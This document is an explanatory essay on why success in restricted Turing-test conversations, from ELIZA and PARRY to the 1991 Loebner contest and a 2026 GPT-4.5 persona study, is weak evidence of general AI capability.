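# Why success in narrow conversation misleads judgments of general AI capability

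## What conversation tests measure and what people infer from them

In a Turing test, or imitation game, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports such a test of GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text, usually with further training on feedback, and writes by continuing the text it receives. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when its prompt (text someone supplies to steer it) gave it a character to play, and in 36% when the prompt did not.

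Both prompts instructed GPT-4.5 to convince the judge in a Turing test that it was human. The persona prompt also instructed it to play a young, introverted character who knows internet culture and uses slang. The model's training, and whatever it knew about chemistry or contract law, were the same under both prompts. But someone who saw only the games with the persona prompt would probably have a much higher opinion of the model than someone who saw only the games without it.

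People often infer broad ability from a convincing conversation. This inference can be poor even when the conclusion is true. The leading models of late 2026 do have broad abilities, but five minutes of chat is weak evidence of them. Someone who dismissed GPT-4.5 after talking to it without its persona would also have judged its abilities on too little evidence.

### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a test in its place, based on a game. In the first version, an interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman and questions both, ideally by teleprinter so that their voices don't reveal who is who. The man tries to make the interrogator misidentify them, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether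 the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

Most researchers now treat the three-party test as standard. A judge questions two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and decides which is human. Jones and Bergen used this test. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human, so 50% is chance. In the simpler two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is human or machine.

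Turing's game was a strong test because the judge could choose the subject. In his sample questions, the judge asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame. Turing wrote that questions and answers can bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he again said the judge could ask "anything", according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* in IEEE Spectrum.

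A builder who knows the subject of the conversation in advance can store good answers to the likely questions. Otherwise the machine has to cope with sonnets, sums and chess, and with the judge's follow-up questions, which are too many to write out beforehand. Turing compared the game to an oral examination (viva voce), which shows whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet why "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day". The writer replies that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the writer has to explain why nobody wants to be compared to one.

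Turing claimed less for the game than some later writers have. A machine might think and still play badly, so success is, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts it, a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one. Turing also let the witnesses boast of their strength or heroism as much as they like, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". The conversation can therefore be about any subject, but the game tests only what a witness can do through a teleprinter.

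### Why the 70% forecast is not a pass mark

Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. Some people have since treated this prediction as a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges for five minutes. The organisers of a 2014 event at the Royal Society in London announced on that basis that a program had passed.

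Turing's paper gives the rule little support. He offered the forecast as a statement of his "own beliefs" after he had finished describing the game, and wrote that the only satisfactory support for it would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. The standard in the game itself was whether the interrogator errs as often as when a man plays, with no fixed percentage. *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* calls the forecast a "throwaway remark". A judge who is right 70% of the time is also doing much better than guessing, whereas on the reading in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a machine passes only when judges do no better than chance.

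Turing's later prediction supports the same conclusion. In the 1952 broadcast he said that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand any chance with no questions barred. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in HuffPost UK's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, concludes that Turing cannot have regarded the level he expected by 2000 as a pass. Turing may have grown more cautious in the fifteen months or so between the paper and the broadcast, but it would be odd to expect a pass by 2000 and then move the date to 2052 or later without comment.

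Turing never set a pass mark for his test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the length and the number of exchanges as adjustable parameters, and only Turing's forecast gives them fixed values. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, scholars have scored the game by the forecast's 70% figure, by whether the machine does better than chance at persuading the judge, and by comparison with the game between a man and a woman. Readers can therefore learn little from a report that a machine "passed the Turing test" unless they know who the judges were, what they could ask, how long they had and which score was used.

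### ELIZA

Sixteen years after Turing's paper, *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a small program that Weizenbaum had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to answer typed English sentences. The program showed that a conversation can require only simple software. Weizenbaum illustrated the method with the sentence "You are very helpful".

1. The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. It finds "you".
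2. During the same scan it swaps pronouns. "You" becomes "I", and the sentence now reads "I are very helpful".
3. It tries the patterns that the script lists under "you", one after another. A pattern that needs the words "I remind you of" fails. The next needs "I are", with any words or none on either side, and it fits. What follows "I are" is "very helpful", and the program keeps that piece.
4. It attaches the piece to a stock opening and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

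The reply does not depend on the meaning of "helpful". The program would have answered "You are very triangular" with "What makes you think I am very triangular".

A few refinements made the program's mechanism harder to notice. Each pattern had several stock openings, and the program used them all before repeating one. It also ranked keywords. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I", so the program could ask whom in particular the user had in mind. When a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had said earlier about "my" mother or "my" boyfriend. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by then held about 50 keywords.

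ELIZA's role mattered as much as its rules. Weizenbaum's script had it answer roughly as a Rogerian psychotherapist would, largely by repeating the patient's own words. He chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The patient also credits the psychiatrist with background knowledge, insight and reasoning, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

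Some people who tried ELIZA were "very hard to convince" that it was not human. Weizenbaum did not report how many, so the evidence is anecdotal. The tendency to read understanding into the output of a simple conversation program is now called the ELIZA effect, and it can persist in people who know how the program works. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum meant to study how people come to mistake such a program for artificial intelligence. Then Bernie Cosell wrote a copy in the programming language Lisp, the copy spread over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and the same mistake took hold in the research community.

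Weizenbaum also wrote that the crucial test of understanding is the ability "to draw valid conclusions" from what one hears, not the ability to continue a conversation. ELIZA could not do this because it discarded nearly everything that users typed.

### From one conversation to general capability

Not every conversation asks for much understanding. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, argued that how much is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation. Letting a stranger talk about his mother takes very little, and settling an insurance claim takes a good deal more. An observer who reasons from one conversation to a machine's general powers passes over this difference, usually without spelling out the steps. Written out, they form a chain of three claims:

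- The machine succeeded in this conversation.
- It would succeed in conversation generally, on other subjects, with other judges and for longer.
- It would succeed at other tasks.

The observer has seen evidence for the opening claim only. Everything after it is extrapolation, and the doubts multiply. Someone who gives each of the two steps an 80% chance of holding should give the conclusion about 64% by this route, and 80% is generous for a chat of five minutes. (The figures are only an illustration.)

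The last claim in the chain is about general capability, the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks. These include tasks that the system's makers did not choose, because makers can prepare for the ones they choose. A domain is a subject, such as finance, while a task is something to be done, such as transferring money. A program that talks fluently about finance can still fail at a transfer, for example by sending the money to the wrong account.

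Whether success in a conversation test is evidence of general capability is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A spelling test has good construct validity for spelling but hardly any for literary judgment, however carefully the examiner marks it. Jones and Bergen suggest that a Turing test measures humanlikeness rather than directly measuring intelligence, and their results support this reading. Adding a paragraph about slang and shyness to the prompt doubled the win rate, which should not have happened if the win rate mainly tracked general capability.

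Jones and Bergen do not think the prompt's role undermines the pass. They point out that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that in a three-party game the machine has to seem more human than a real person who is trying just as hard, which simple tricks alone could not achieve. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass for human in a short conversation, but it does not extend to claims about other tasks. The difference in results between the two prompts is still some evidence about ability, because GPT-4.5 without the persona had the same goal and much the same background information, yet failed to work out for itself how to come across as a person.

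This chain of inference can fail at three points, and one is the restriction of the test. A restricted test limits the topic, the role, the permitted questions or the time, and each limit removes situations that would expose a weak machine. ELIZA's psychiatric role did this by design. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, describes Turing's game as a conversation "of any topic and tenor" and objects that the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for conversation programs, limited both. Success under such limits may be genuine and still be weak evidence of general conversational ability.

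Verdicts also depend on the judge's expectations. As Jones and Bergen stress, a judge who calls a witness "human" is judging how well it fits their idea of people, or how badly it fits their idea of machines. Both ideas can be out of date. Expectations distort inferences from conversation to other tasks, too. People who discuss contracts well can often draft one, so observers tend to assume that a machine that discusses contracts well can also draft one.

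Selection is the remaining weak point, because audiences seldom see a random sample of a machine's conversations. Someone has usually picked the system, the prompt or the transcript. Jones and Bergen report that they tried five prompts and seven language models in an exploratory study and carried the best performers forward. They then tested their choices in new games, so a lucky streak in the exploratory round cannot account for the 73%. But that figure was still achieved with the best prompt they had found. They note that without a prompt, a language model would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI.

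## Why a pass in a restricted conversation is weak evidence: the theoretical arguments

How much a pass should change someone's opinion of a machine depends on how often systems with broad ability pass the test and how often systems without it do. People can easily forget the second rate after an impressive conversation.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 systems are broad, so each has a 10% chance of being broad before anyone tests it. A restricted test, such as a few minutes on an agreed subject, is easy enough that 90% of the broad systems and 60% of the narrow ones pass. In an open test, the judge may ask anything and tries hard to catch the machine out, so the pass rates fall to 80% for the broad systems and 5% for the narrow ones.

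| | Restricted test | Open test |
|---|---|---|
| Broad systems that pass, out of 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Narrow systems that pass, out of 900 | 540 | 45 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 16 |
| Share of passing systems that are broad | 14% | 64% |

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9 after a pass in the restricted test, and 16 to 9 after a pass in the open one. More broad systems pass the restricted test than the open one, but a pass in the restricted test is weaker evidence because 540 narrow systems also pass it. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a system is broad should be 60% confident after it passes the restricted test, or 94% confident after it passes the open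 one.

On these numbers, a failure in the restricted test is more informative than a pass. Only 10 broad systems fail, compared with 360 narrow ones, so a failure lowers the probability that a system is broad from 10% to under 3%. But this assumes that broad systems pass 90% of the time, and GPT-4.5's results without its persona prompt suggest they may not.

Repeating the restricted test helps only if each repetition gives a narrow system an independent chance to fail. If the chances were independent, seven passes in a row would have a likelihood ratio of about 17, slightly higher than the ratio for one pass in the open test. But 60% of narrow systems may pass because their makers have prepared good answers on that subject. In that case, the same systems would pass every time, and the seventh pass would add almost no evidence.

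Much of the philosophical dispute over the Turing test bears on how often a narrow system could pass and what would change that rate.

### Limiting the topic

Shieber refereed the first Loebner contest in 1991, where the rules limited each conversation to one subject and barred judges from using "trickery or guile". His objection to the rules rests on the difference between a domain, such as finance, and a task, such as withdrawing money from a bank account. Anyone can check whether a machine withdrew the right sum from the right account, but there is no similar check on whether it has "done finance".

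Narrowing the domain does not necessarily make a task easier. Shieber remarks that Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines, would have had no more success with his design if he had settled for multiplying only even numbers. The machine would still have had to multiply. Similarly, a program that could really converse about Washington, DC, would need most of the abilities required to converse about anything else. Limiting the topic therefore helps a program that doesn't understand what people say to it much more than one that does, because the programmer can anticipate the questions.

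The limit is also hard to state. Before the contest, the referees and the prize committee tried to decide which questions a judge could fairly ask, and someone proposed allowing whatever one might say to a stranger on an aeroplane. "Are there any zoos in Washington?" was clearly acceptable, and "Is Washington bigger than a breadbasket?" was clearly a trick. A question about marmosets in Washington seemed odd, but one about marmosets in the Washington zoo seemed all right, except to a referee who thought it strayed from the topic of the city. The rule excluded the sort of question that would have helped the judge most, because a person can answer the breadbasket question at once, while a program with a stock of facts about monuments probably can't.

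Turing's argument, as Shieber reconstructs it, starts from the fact that we accept people's conversation as evidence of their intelligence. If nobody can tell a machine's conversation from a person's, we have the same evidence that the machine is intelligent. The argument works only if the conversation can cover any topic, since we don't judge people intelligent from their remarks on a single agreed subject. When the committee limited the topic, it could no longer draw Turing's conclusion, and it still did not have a well-defined task.

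Well-defined tasks can also reward narrow methods. Shieber describes government-sponsored contests for programs that extract information from text, in which entrants gradually adopted keyword-spotting and template-matching because those methods suited the particular task. He concluded that a behavioural test will either be too difficult to serve as a contest or reward tricks that have little to do with intelligence. Since a good score on one task is evidence about that task, someone seeking evidence of general capability would have to set many tasks, including some that the programs' makers did not expect.

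### Dennett's quick probe

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted 2004), defended short tests as long as they were unrestricted. He relied on what he called the quick-probe assumption, that nothing could win Turing's game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. If this is true, a few questions can stand in for a long examination.

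Dennett illustrated this with a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all of these almost certainly offers much else that nobody checked. But a small town that learned of the test could pass it by hiring some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and renting a Rembrandt.

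*Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a summary for an AI mailing list of a chapter by Dennett, reports Dennett's conclusions that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions of it are everywhere. Dennett objected particularly to unspoken limits on what judges may ask. In a passage that Shieber quotes, he blamed them for "drastic overestimation of the powers of actually existing computer systems". Organisers restrict the test anyway because few would enter a contest that no program has any chance of winning. The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the full version is so difficult as to be uninteresting.

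*Turing's Brainchild* compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns delicate judgments about whether the ball went through into indisputable results. The comparison also applies to restricted versions of the test. If the players stand closer to the hoop, the net shows just as reliably whether they scored, but scoring is weaker evidence of skill.

The quick-probe assumption can fail even in an unrestricted test if the machine's makers had the test in mind. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI designed to track rats across a city. If that AI also passed a Turing test, the result would be astonishing and strong evidence of intelligence. But nearly everyone has heard of the test, so the post predicts that the first machines to pass will be built for the purpose. Their success would be much weaker evidence of other abilities.

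GPT-4.5 falls between the rat-tracker and a purpose-built contest program. It is a general language model, but learning to continue human text is close to practice for the game, and the experimenters chose its persona prompt for its performance in earlier games. Dennett's assumption concerns what kinds of machine can produce good conversation, so how likely it is to hold changes when builders find new ways to produce it. A longer test helps to the extent that it takes the machine beyond what its makers prepared for, so an extra hour of the expected questions would add little.

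### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that any conversational performance, however good, could guarantee intelligence. Block imagined a machine that works as follows.

1. Programmers list every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words.
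2. They keep the strings in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To make the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It carries on like this for the hour.

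The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, the credit would belong to the programmer who thought of the pun and stored it.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block roughly estimated that if there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's test takes about 100 sentences, there are $10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. This defends his thesis well, but it does not make a pass weaker evidence, because a machine that cannot exist will never be among the narrow systems that pass.

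Two of Block's less famous remarks matter more for real tests. The first is that people in a long test misread sentences, lose interest and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them would not need a perfect answer to everything. The second is that such a machine might combine a fairly small store of prepared conversations with "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. Such a hybrid is realistic, and a short test on a known subject would suit it well.

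Block also distrusted judges. A gullible judge may accept a mindless program, while a sharp one may reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style. A test scored on humanlikeness can therefore err in both directions, and a longer conversation gives the sharp judge more chances to notice the style.

Block thought that even a longer test would not, in principle, expose the lookup machine, because the programmers could prepare a larger store for a test of any fixed length. He argued that leaving the length open would not settle the matter either, since people also die or run out of memory at some point. But the amount of extra storage required is a practical question, and the best answer to Block depends on it.

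### Evidence short of proof

The philosopher James Moor had taken a more modest view of the test in 1976. He regarded a pass as "a source of good inductive evidence" that a machine thinks, which later findings could overturn. Block's machine does not refute this view, because evidence can be good even if the conclusion could logically be false. Moor's position fits the likelihood calculation well, but it leaves open how good the evidence is.

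Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, finds two inferences in Moor's position. The first is from a sample of sensible replies to a general capacity to give them. The second is from the replies to intelligence, which Moor took to be their best explanation. Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that the replies are better explained by the machine following a particular computational procedure. Moor answered that intelligence explains them at least as well.

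Stalker's objection is strongest for restricted tests, where we can often identify the procedure that produces the replies. ELIZA's keyword rules, for example, fully explain its psychiatric interviews. In a long conversation on many subjects, saying that the machine follows some procedure explains very little until someone specifies one that could produce its replies.

Shieber drew on theoretical computer science for firmer support than Moor's. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a prover randomly chosen questions until the chance of the verifier being wrong is known and very small. His example uses two graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The prover claims that they differ in structure. The verifier secretly picks one, rearranges it to hide which one it was, and asks the prover to identify it. A capable prover can always do this if the graphs differ, but if they have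 the same structure, it can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

Shieber treats conversation in a similar way. Here, a machine has a general capacity if it replies sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. If a judge samples $k$ conversations at random from the whole range, the probability that a machine without this capacity replies sensibly in at least three-quarters of them is less than $e^{-k/16}$. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000.

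A single conversation provides almost no assurance of this kind, because a machine that can handle slightly under half of all conversations has nearly an even chance of doing well in it.

Shieber compares the method to estimating how much of a dartboard is red by throwing darts at it at random. A restricted test is like throwing every dart at one area. A thousand throws will measure that area very accurately but leave the rest unknown. Shieber notes that if the questioner keeps to subjects the program handles well, the result is a "cooked demo", which can convince an onlooker but gives no information about general capacity. The onlooker doesn't know how the questioner chose the questions.

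Multiple passes also have to be independent to strengthen the evidence. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by relaying each judge's messages to the other, so both judges have a sensible conversation to which the program contributes nothing.

Judges in actual tests do not sample at random from all possible conversations. A skilled judge can do better than random by following up on weak answers, as Shieber points out. But a judge who opens with a greeting and moves on to hobbies samples a small and predictable part of those conversations, even if the rules allow any question.

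### How much a machine could memorise

Shieber's answer to Block combines this sampling argument with a limit on storage. A lookup machine needs an entry for every possible conversation, so its storage must double with each additional bit of information in the conversation. Shieber generously estimates that the whole universe could store $10^{200}$ bits, which about 670 doublings would use up. English carries roughly one bit per character, or five per word, so 670 bits is about 140 words, less than a minute of speech. If the estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the length would rise only to about 800 words, still well within five minutes.

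A machine the size of the universe could not store a sensible reply for every possible one-minute conversation. This result depends on the judge's freedom to say anything. Suppose the rules and the topic leave the judge only 20 likely remarks at each turn. Three turns then require 8,420 stored replies, which a few people could write in some weeks. Ten turns require more than ten trillion. Under tight restrictions, then, a program that only looks up its answers is practical for a very short test but not for a longer one.

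Shieber claimed only to have answered Block, and he left open that some other argument against the test might succeed. The storage bound rules out only machines that have memorised everything. ELIZA stored very little, so the bound doesn't rule it out. A judge can catch a small program full of tricks only by asking questions that the tricks don't cover. Even a machine that can clearly reply sensibly to anything has shown only that it can converse.

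Block did not accept that a limit on storage would rescue the definition of intelligence. He imagined a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and so replies exactly as that person would. It would not need a vast store of answers, but in his view it still would not be intelligent. This disagreement hardly matters to a forecaster, because if the simulation could do everything the person could, it would have the same general capability, whether or not it counted as intelligent. A machine's inner workings matter to a forecaster because they help predict how it will do on untried tasks, and reliance on lookup suggests it will do poorly on them.

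### Narrow success as a first step

A convincing conversation may not even be a step towards general capability. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating any improvement in a program as progress along a continuous path that ends in general intelligence. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists a version of it among the mistakes that have repeatedly made researchers overconfident.

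Shieber illustrated the mistake with an imaginary prize, founded in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight of the year. Someone with springs on his shoes wins the first contest. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everyone builds bigger springs for the next one. The records may improve every year, but springs will never make people fly. Shieber notes that Dreyfus had made much the same point about climbing trees to reach the moon.

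The analogy is persuasive where a method has a clear limit. Adding keywords to ELIZA would have kept some conversations going for longer, but the program would have been no better at drawing conclusions from what people told it. This does not show that every narrow success has such a limit. Shieber contrasts his imaginary contest with a real one, the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1959. The basic science was in place by then, and the *Gossamer Condor* won in 1977 by flying a half-mile figure-eight course. A rival aircraft that managed only part of that distance was still on the right path, but because a man on springs also left the ground, a spectator could tell which approach was promising only by looking at how each one worked.

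In 1994 Shieber thought it would be a long time before anyone could directly attempt a valid test of intelligent behaviour. Three decades later, language models trained to continue text could compete with people in a three-party test, and the same training had given them abilities that have little to do with small talk. Dreyfus and Mitchell are right that one cannot infer such a development from success in a narrow contest, but their argument does not rule it out. If abilities tend to be correlated across language models, which is a statistical question, then a good conversation with one of them is better evidence of its other abilities than an equally good conversation with ELIZA would be.

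## Contests and early trials, 1972 to 2019

If the theoretical arguments are right, a program with almost no understanding should do well when a restricted topic or an assumed role hides its weaknesses, and badly when the judge can ask anything. Between 1972 and 2019, psychiatrists, a prize committee and many hobby programmers produced evidence on this, most of them without intending to.

### PARRY

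In the early 1970s Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, wrote PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. He wanted to test a theory that paranoid patients search everything they hear for ill will, and he needed a way to judge the simulation. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) chose a criterion much like Turing's. They would count the program a success if psychiatrists conducting a diagnostic interview could not distinguish its behaviour from a patient's.

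PARRY compared each typed sentence with stored word patterns, which Colby had classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. "You belong in a hospital" and "Does the Mafia know you are here?" both matched malevolent patterns. The program kept running scores for fear, anger and mistrust. A physical threat raised fear, an insult raised anger, and either one raised mistrust, while a kind or neutral remark let the scores fall. PARRY then picked a reply from lists of ready-made sentences, based on the type of remark, the topic and the current scores. If a remark matched no pattern, the program asked what the interviewer meant, continued with its own topic or started another. In one interview the psychiatrist asked PARRY about itself, and within three replies it had gone from a visit to a racetrack to crooked gambling and the power of gangsters.

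The best-known trial appears in Colby and Hilf (1972), *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…*. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a paranoid patient and the program PARRY by teletype, without knowing that either was a program. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interview in each pair was with a program, and asked which. Of the 41 who answered, 21 were right. In case psychiatrists knew too little about computers, Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who answered were right, so both groups did about as well as guessing.

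These judges could only read the interviews, and the interviewers, who could have asked anything, had no reason to try to expose a machine. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*, explained that they did not tell interviewers in an earlier trial about the program because a judge who hears that one is involved stops examining the patient and starts trying to catch the machine. This precaution is sensible for testing a theory of paranoia, but it removes the questions most useful for finding out what the program can do. Colby and Hilf wrote that the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computing who conducted the interviews themselves, and that PARRY would fail such a test.

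### Roles that excuse failure

In a 1974 response to the PARRY experiment, which Shieber quotes, Weizenbaum satirically announced a program that behaved exactly like an autistic patient, which he took to mean that it never responded. He said it ran on an ordinary typewriter with no computer attached. His picture of autism was crude, but his argument against PARRY was good. If the person a program imitates would also fail to answer sensibly, judges will have trouble telling the two apart, and that difficulty is not evidence of the program's ability.

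ELIZA's psychiatric role had excused its ignorance, but PARRY's role as a paranoid patient excused a worse fault, its failure to understand what was said. A paranoid patient may ignore the question, change the subject or take offence at nothing, just as a program does when it hasn't understood. Shieber called this strategy "PARRY's finesse".

The effect is easy to see in terms of likelihood ratios. Suppose that a weak program gives irrelevant answers to 40% of questions and that ordinary people do so 2% of the time. Each irrelevant answer should then multiply the judge's odds that the witness is a machine by 20. If paranoid patients give irrelevant answers 30% of the time, the same answer multiplies the odds by only 1.3. (I.e. the judge hears the same nonsense and learns next to nothing from it. The percentages are invented.)

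While still building the program, the developers saw how much depended on the role it played. Over about a year, dozens of clinicians tried early versions, and all but three, who diagnosed brain damage, judged the program paranoid. Colby and colleagues attributed the brain damage diagnoses to the program's poor grasp of language, which made it give tangential replies. Most of the clinicians, it seems, took the same weakness for paranoia or overlooked it. The developers also noticed that a person who joked or played games at the keyboard became hard to tell from a program, so a role can make a human hard to identify too.

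### The first Loebner contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York businessman, promised $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test. Robert Epstein, a psychologist who directed the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, organised the first contest with a committee that included Dennett and Weizenbaum. They spent almost two years planning it and did not believe any program could survive open questioning. In *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009), Epstein recalls that the committee "took great pains to protect the computers".

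Each entrant chose a single topic for their terminal, and judges had to keep to it and avoid "trickery or guile". The committee advertised for judges in newspapers, mentioning little besides typing, and picked people with no expertise in computer science. At the interviews, applicants chatted with a copy of ELIZA on a laptop that wasn't wired to anything. Seibel reports in *Turing Test, Etc* (1992) that over half of them said afterwards that they had chatted with a human.

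The contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston, with ten judges and six programs. The organisers had planned on four confederates, but some of the rented computers failed and only two could take part. Shieber wrote that the organisers cut the conversations from about fifteen minutes to about seven to suit the press's deadlines, but Epstein wrote that the judges changed terminals about every 13 minutes. The transcript times fit Epstein's figure better, since the extracts Shieber quotes from one conversation span just over seven minutes.

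Each judge ranked the eight terminals from least to most human, then drew a line across the ranking to separate the machines from the people. The ranking decided the prize and the line was only for information, but the result that people remember came from the line.

| Topic | Witness | Judges who were wrong, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Women's clothing | Person | 0 |
| Shakespeare's plays | Person | 3 |
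| Whimsical conversation | Program (Joseph Weintraub) | 5 |
| Problems in romantic relationships | Program (Peter and Kenneth Colby) | 2 |
| Second-grade school topics | Program | 1 |
| Burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk | Three programs | 0 |

The two human confederates ranked first and second overall. No program passed, because the committee required a median rank at least as good as a confederate's. Weintraub's program came third and won $1,500. The judges mistook programs for people in 8 of 60 verdicts (13%) and people for programs in 3 of 20 (15%), so the two error rates were similar in this small sample.

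### Whimsy and Shakespeare

Most of the programs were poor. The one on dry martinis could not say what gin is made of, and it answered five questions in a row with some version of "I don't know". Weintraub's program was not obviously much more capable, since it relied on keywords and on repeating the judge's words with the pronouns changed. When one judge said that a poet's whimsy differs from most people's, the program repeated the whole sentence in asking how the judge knew that. When the judge asked whether it was repeating things for laughs, it apologised and blamed a missing electronic organiser.

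Shieber pointed out that whimsical conversation is a style, not a topic. Nonsense that would count as failure in a program about Burgundy is acceptable from a whimsical one, and some of its stock lines will fit by chance. Epstein came to much the same view and compared the program to a jester, from whom people expect irrelevant remarks. He also noted that it was the only entry to imitate human typing well, with its pauses and corrections. This may have persuaded some judges, though it has nothing to do with language.

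At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. The referees had discussed that technique the night before, and it was against the rules. His second idea, asking the same question several times, was also against the rules, so even the person who knew the program best did not come up with a permitted way to expose it.

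The misjudged confederate was Cynthia Clay, a writer who knew a great deal about Shakespeare. One judge decided that she was a machine because no human could know that much. She also seemed mechanical because she often quoted long passages word for word and her replies appeared on the screen in bursts rather than letter by letter. The judges seem to have expected computers to have perfect recall and people to be vague. By that standard, a program that knew nothing about Shakespeare was less likely to be judged a machine than a person who knew the plays well.

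The topic rule nearly blocked a much better question. A judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". Shieber describes consternation among the referees, who could not tell whether the question was still about Shakespeare. Clay answered that it was because Cuomo brooded. A program with a stock of facts about the plays would almost certainly have had no answer, because its author would have had no reason to connect Shakespeare with New York politics.

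The audience did far better than the judges. Of the 77 spectators who watched the conversations on large screens and handed in forms, only five labelled Weintraub's program human, compared with half of the judges. Spectators saw more evidence because they could look at several screens, and they could discuss it with one another. Those who claimed to know computer science ranked the terminals much as the others did, which is in slight tension with Shieber's remark that computer experts could readily spot the programs. Perhaps nearly anyone could spot them after watching several conversations and discussing them with others.

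### The dispute over the scoring

Shieber also found a flaw in the line that judges drew. The committee had told them to expect at least two people. After the equipment failure left exactly two, a judge who mistook Clay or the other person for a machine could follow the instructions only by calling a program human. A judge could, however, call a program human and still be right about both people.

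Epstein replied that two of the judges had ignored the instruction and drawn their line after a single terminal. He added that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above one or both confederates, and that the instructions could have forced an error in only two cases. Shieber answered that those two cases were his point, and that PARRY's finesse explained the high rankings.

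Both seem partly right. Even if both forced errors favoured Weintraub, three of the ten judges freely chose to call his program human, so the flaw cannot account for all of his result. But in that case, the reported "half the judges" might have been 30% if some rented computers had worked, and few readers of the next day's papers could have known that.

One afternoon of restricted chat led some observers to overrate computers. The headlines included "Computer fools half of human panel", and Weintraub took out an advertisement for his program as the first to pass the Turing test. Discover (1992) warned readers of the news accounts that computers were not close to human intelligence. Epstein, the organiser, said in a speech after the event that he had learned there had been little progress in the 25 years since ELIZA. Shieber thought this underrated the field and was just as mistaken, because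 the field had progressed on tasks that the contest did not test, and few researchers had entered.

### After the topic limits

In 1992 the committee worried about the whimsy and favoured programs with clear subjects. Weintraub won again with the topic "men vs. women", and won the third contest with "liberal or conservative". In 1994 Thomas Whalen won with a program he had designed to answer questions on one subject. Loebner then asked for rule changes that the committee found objectionable, and it disbanded. From 1995 judges could ask about anything.

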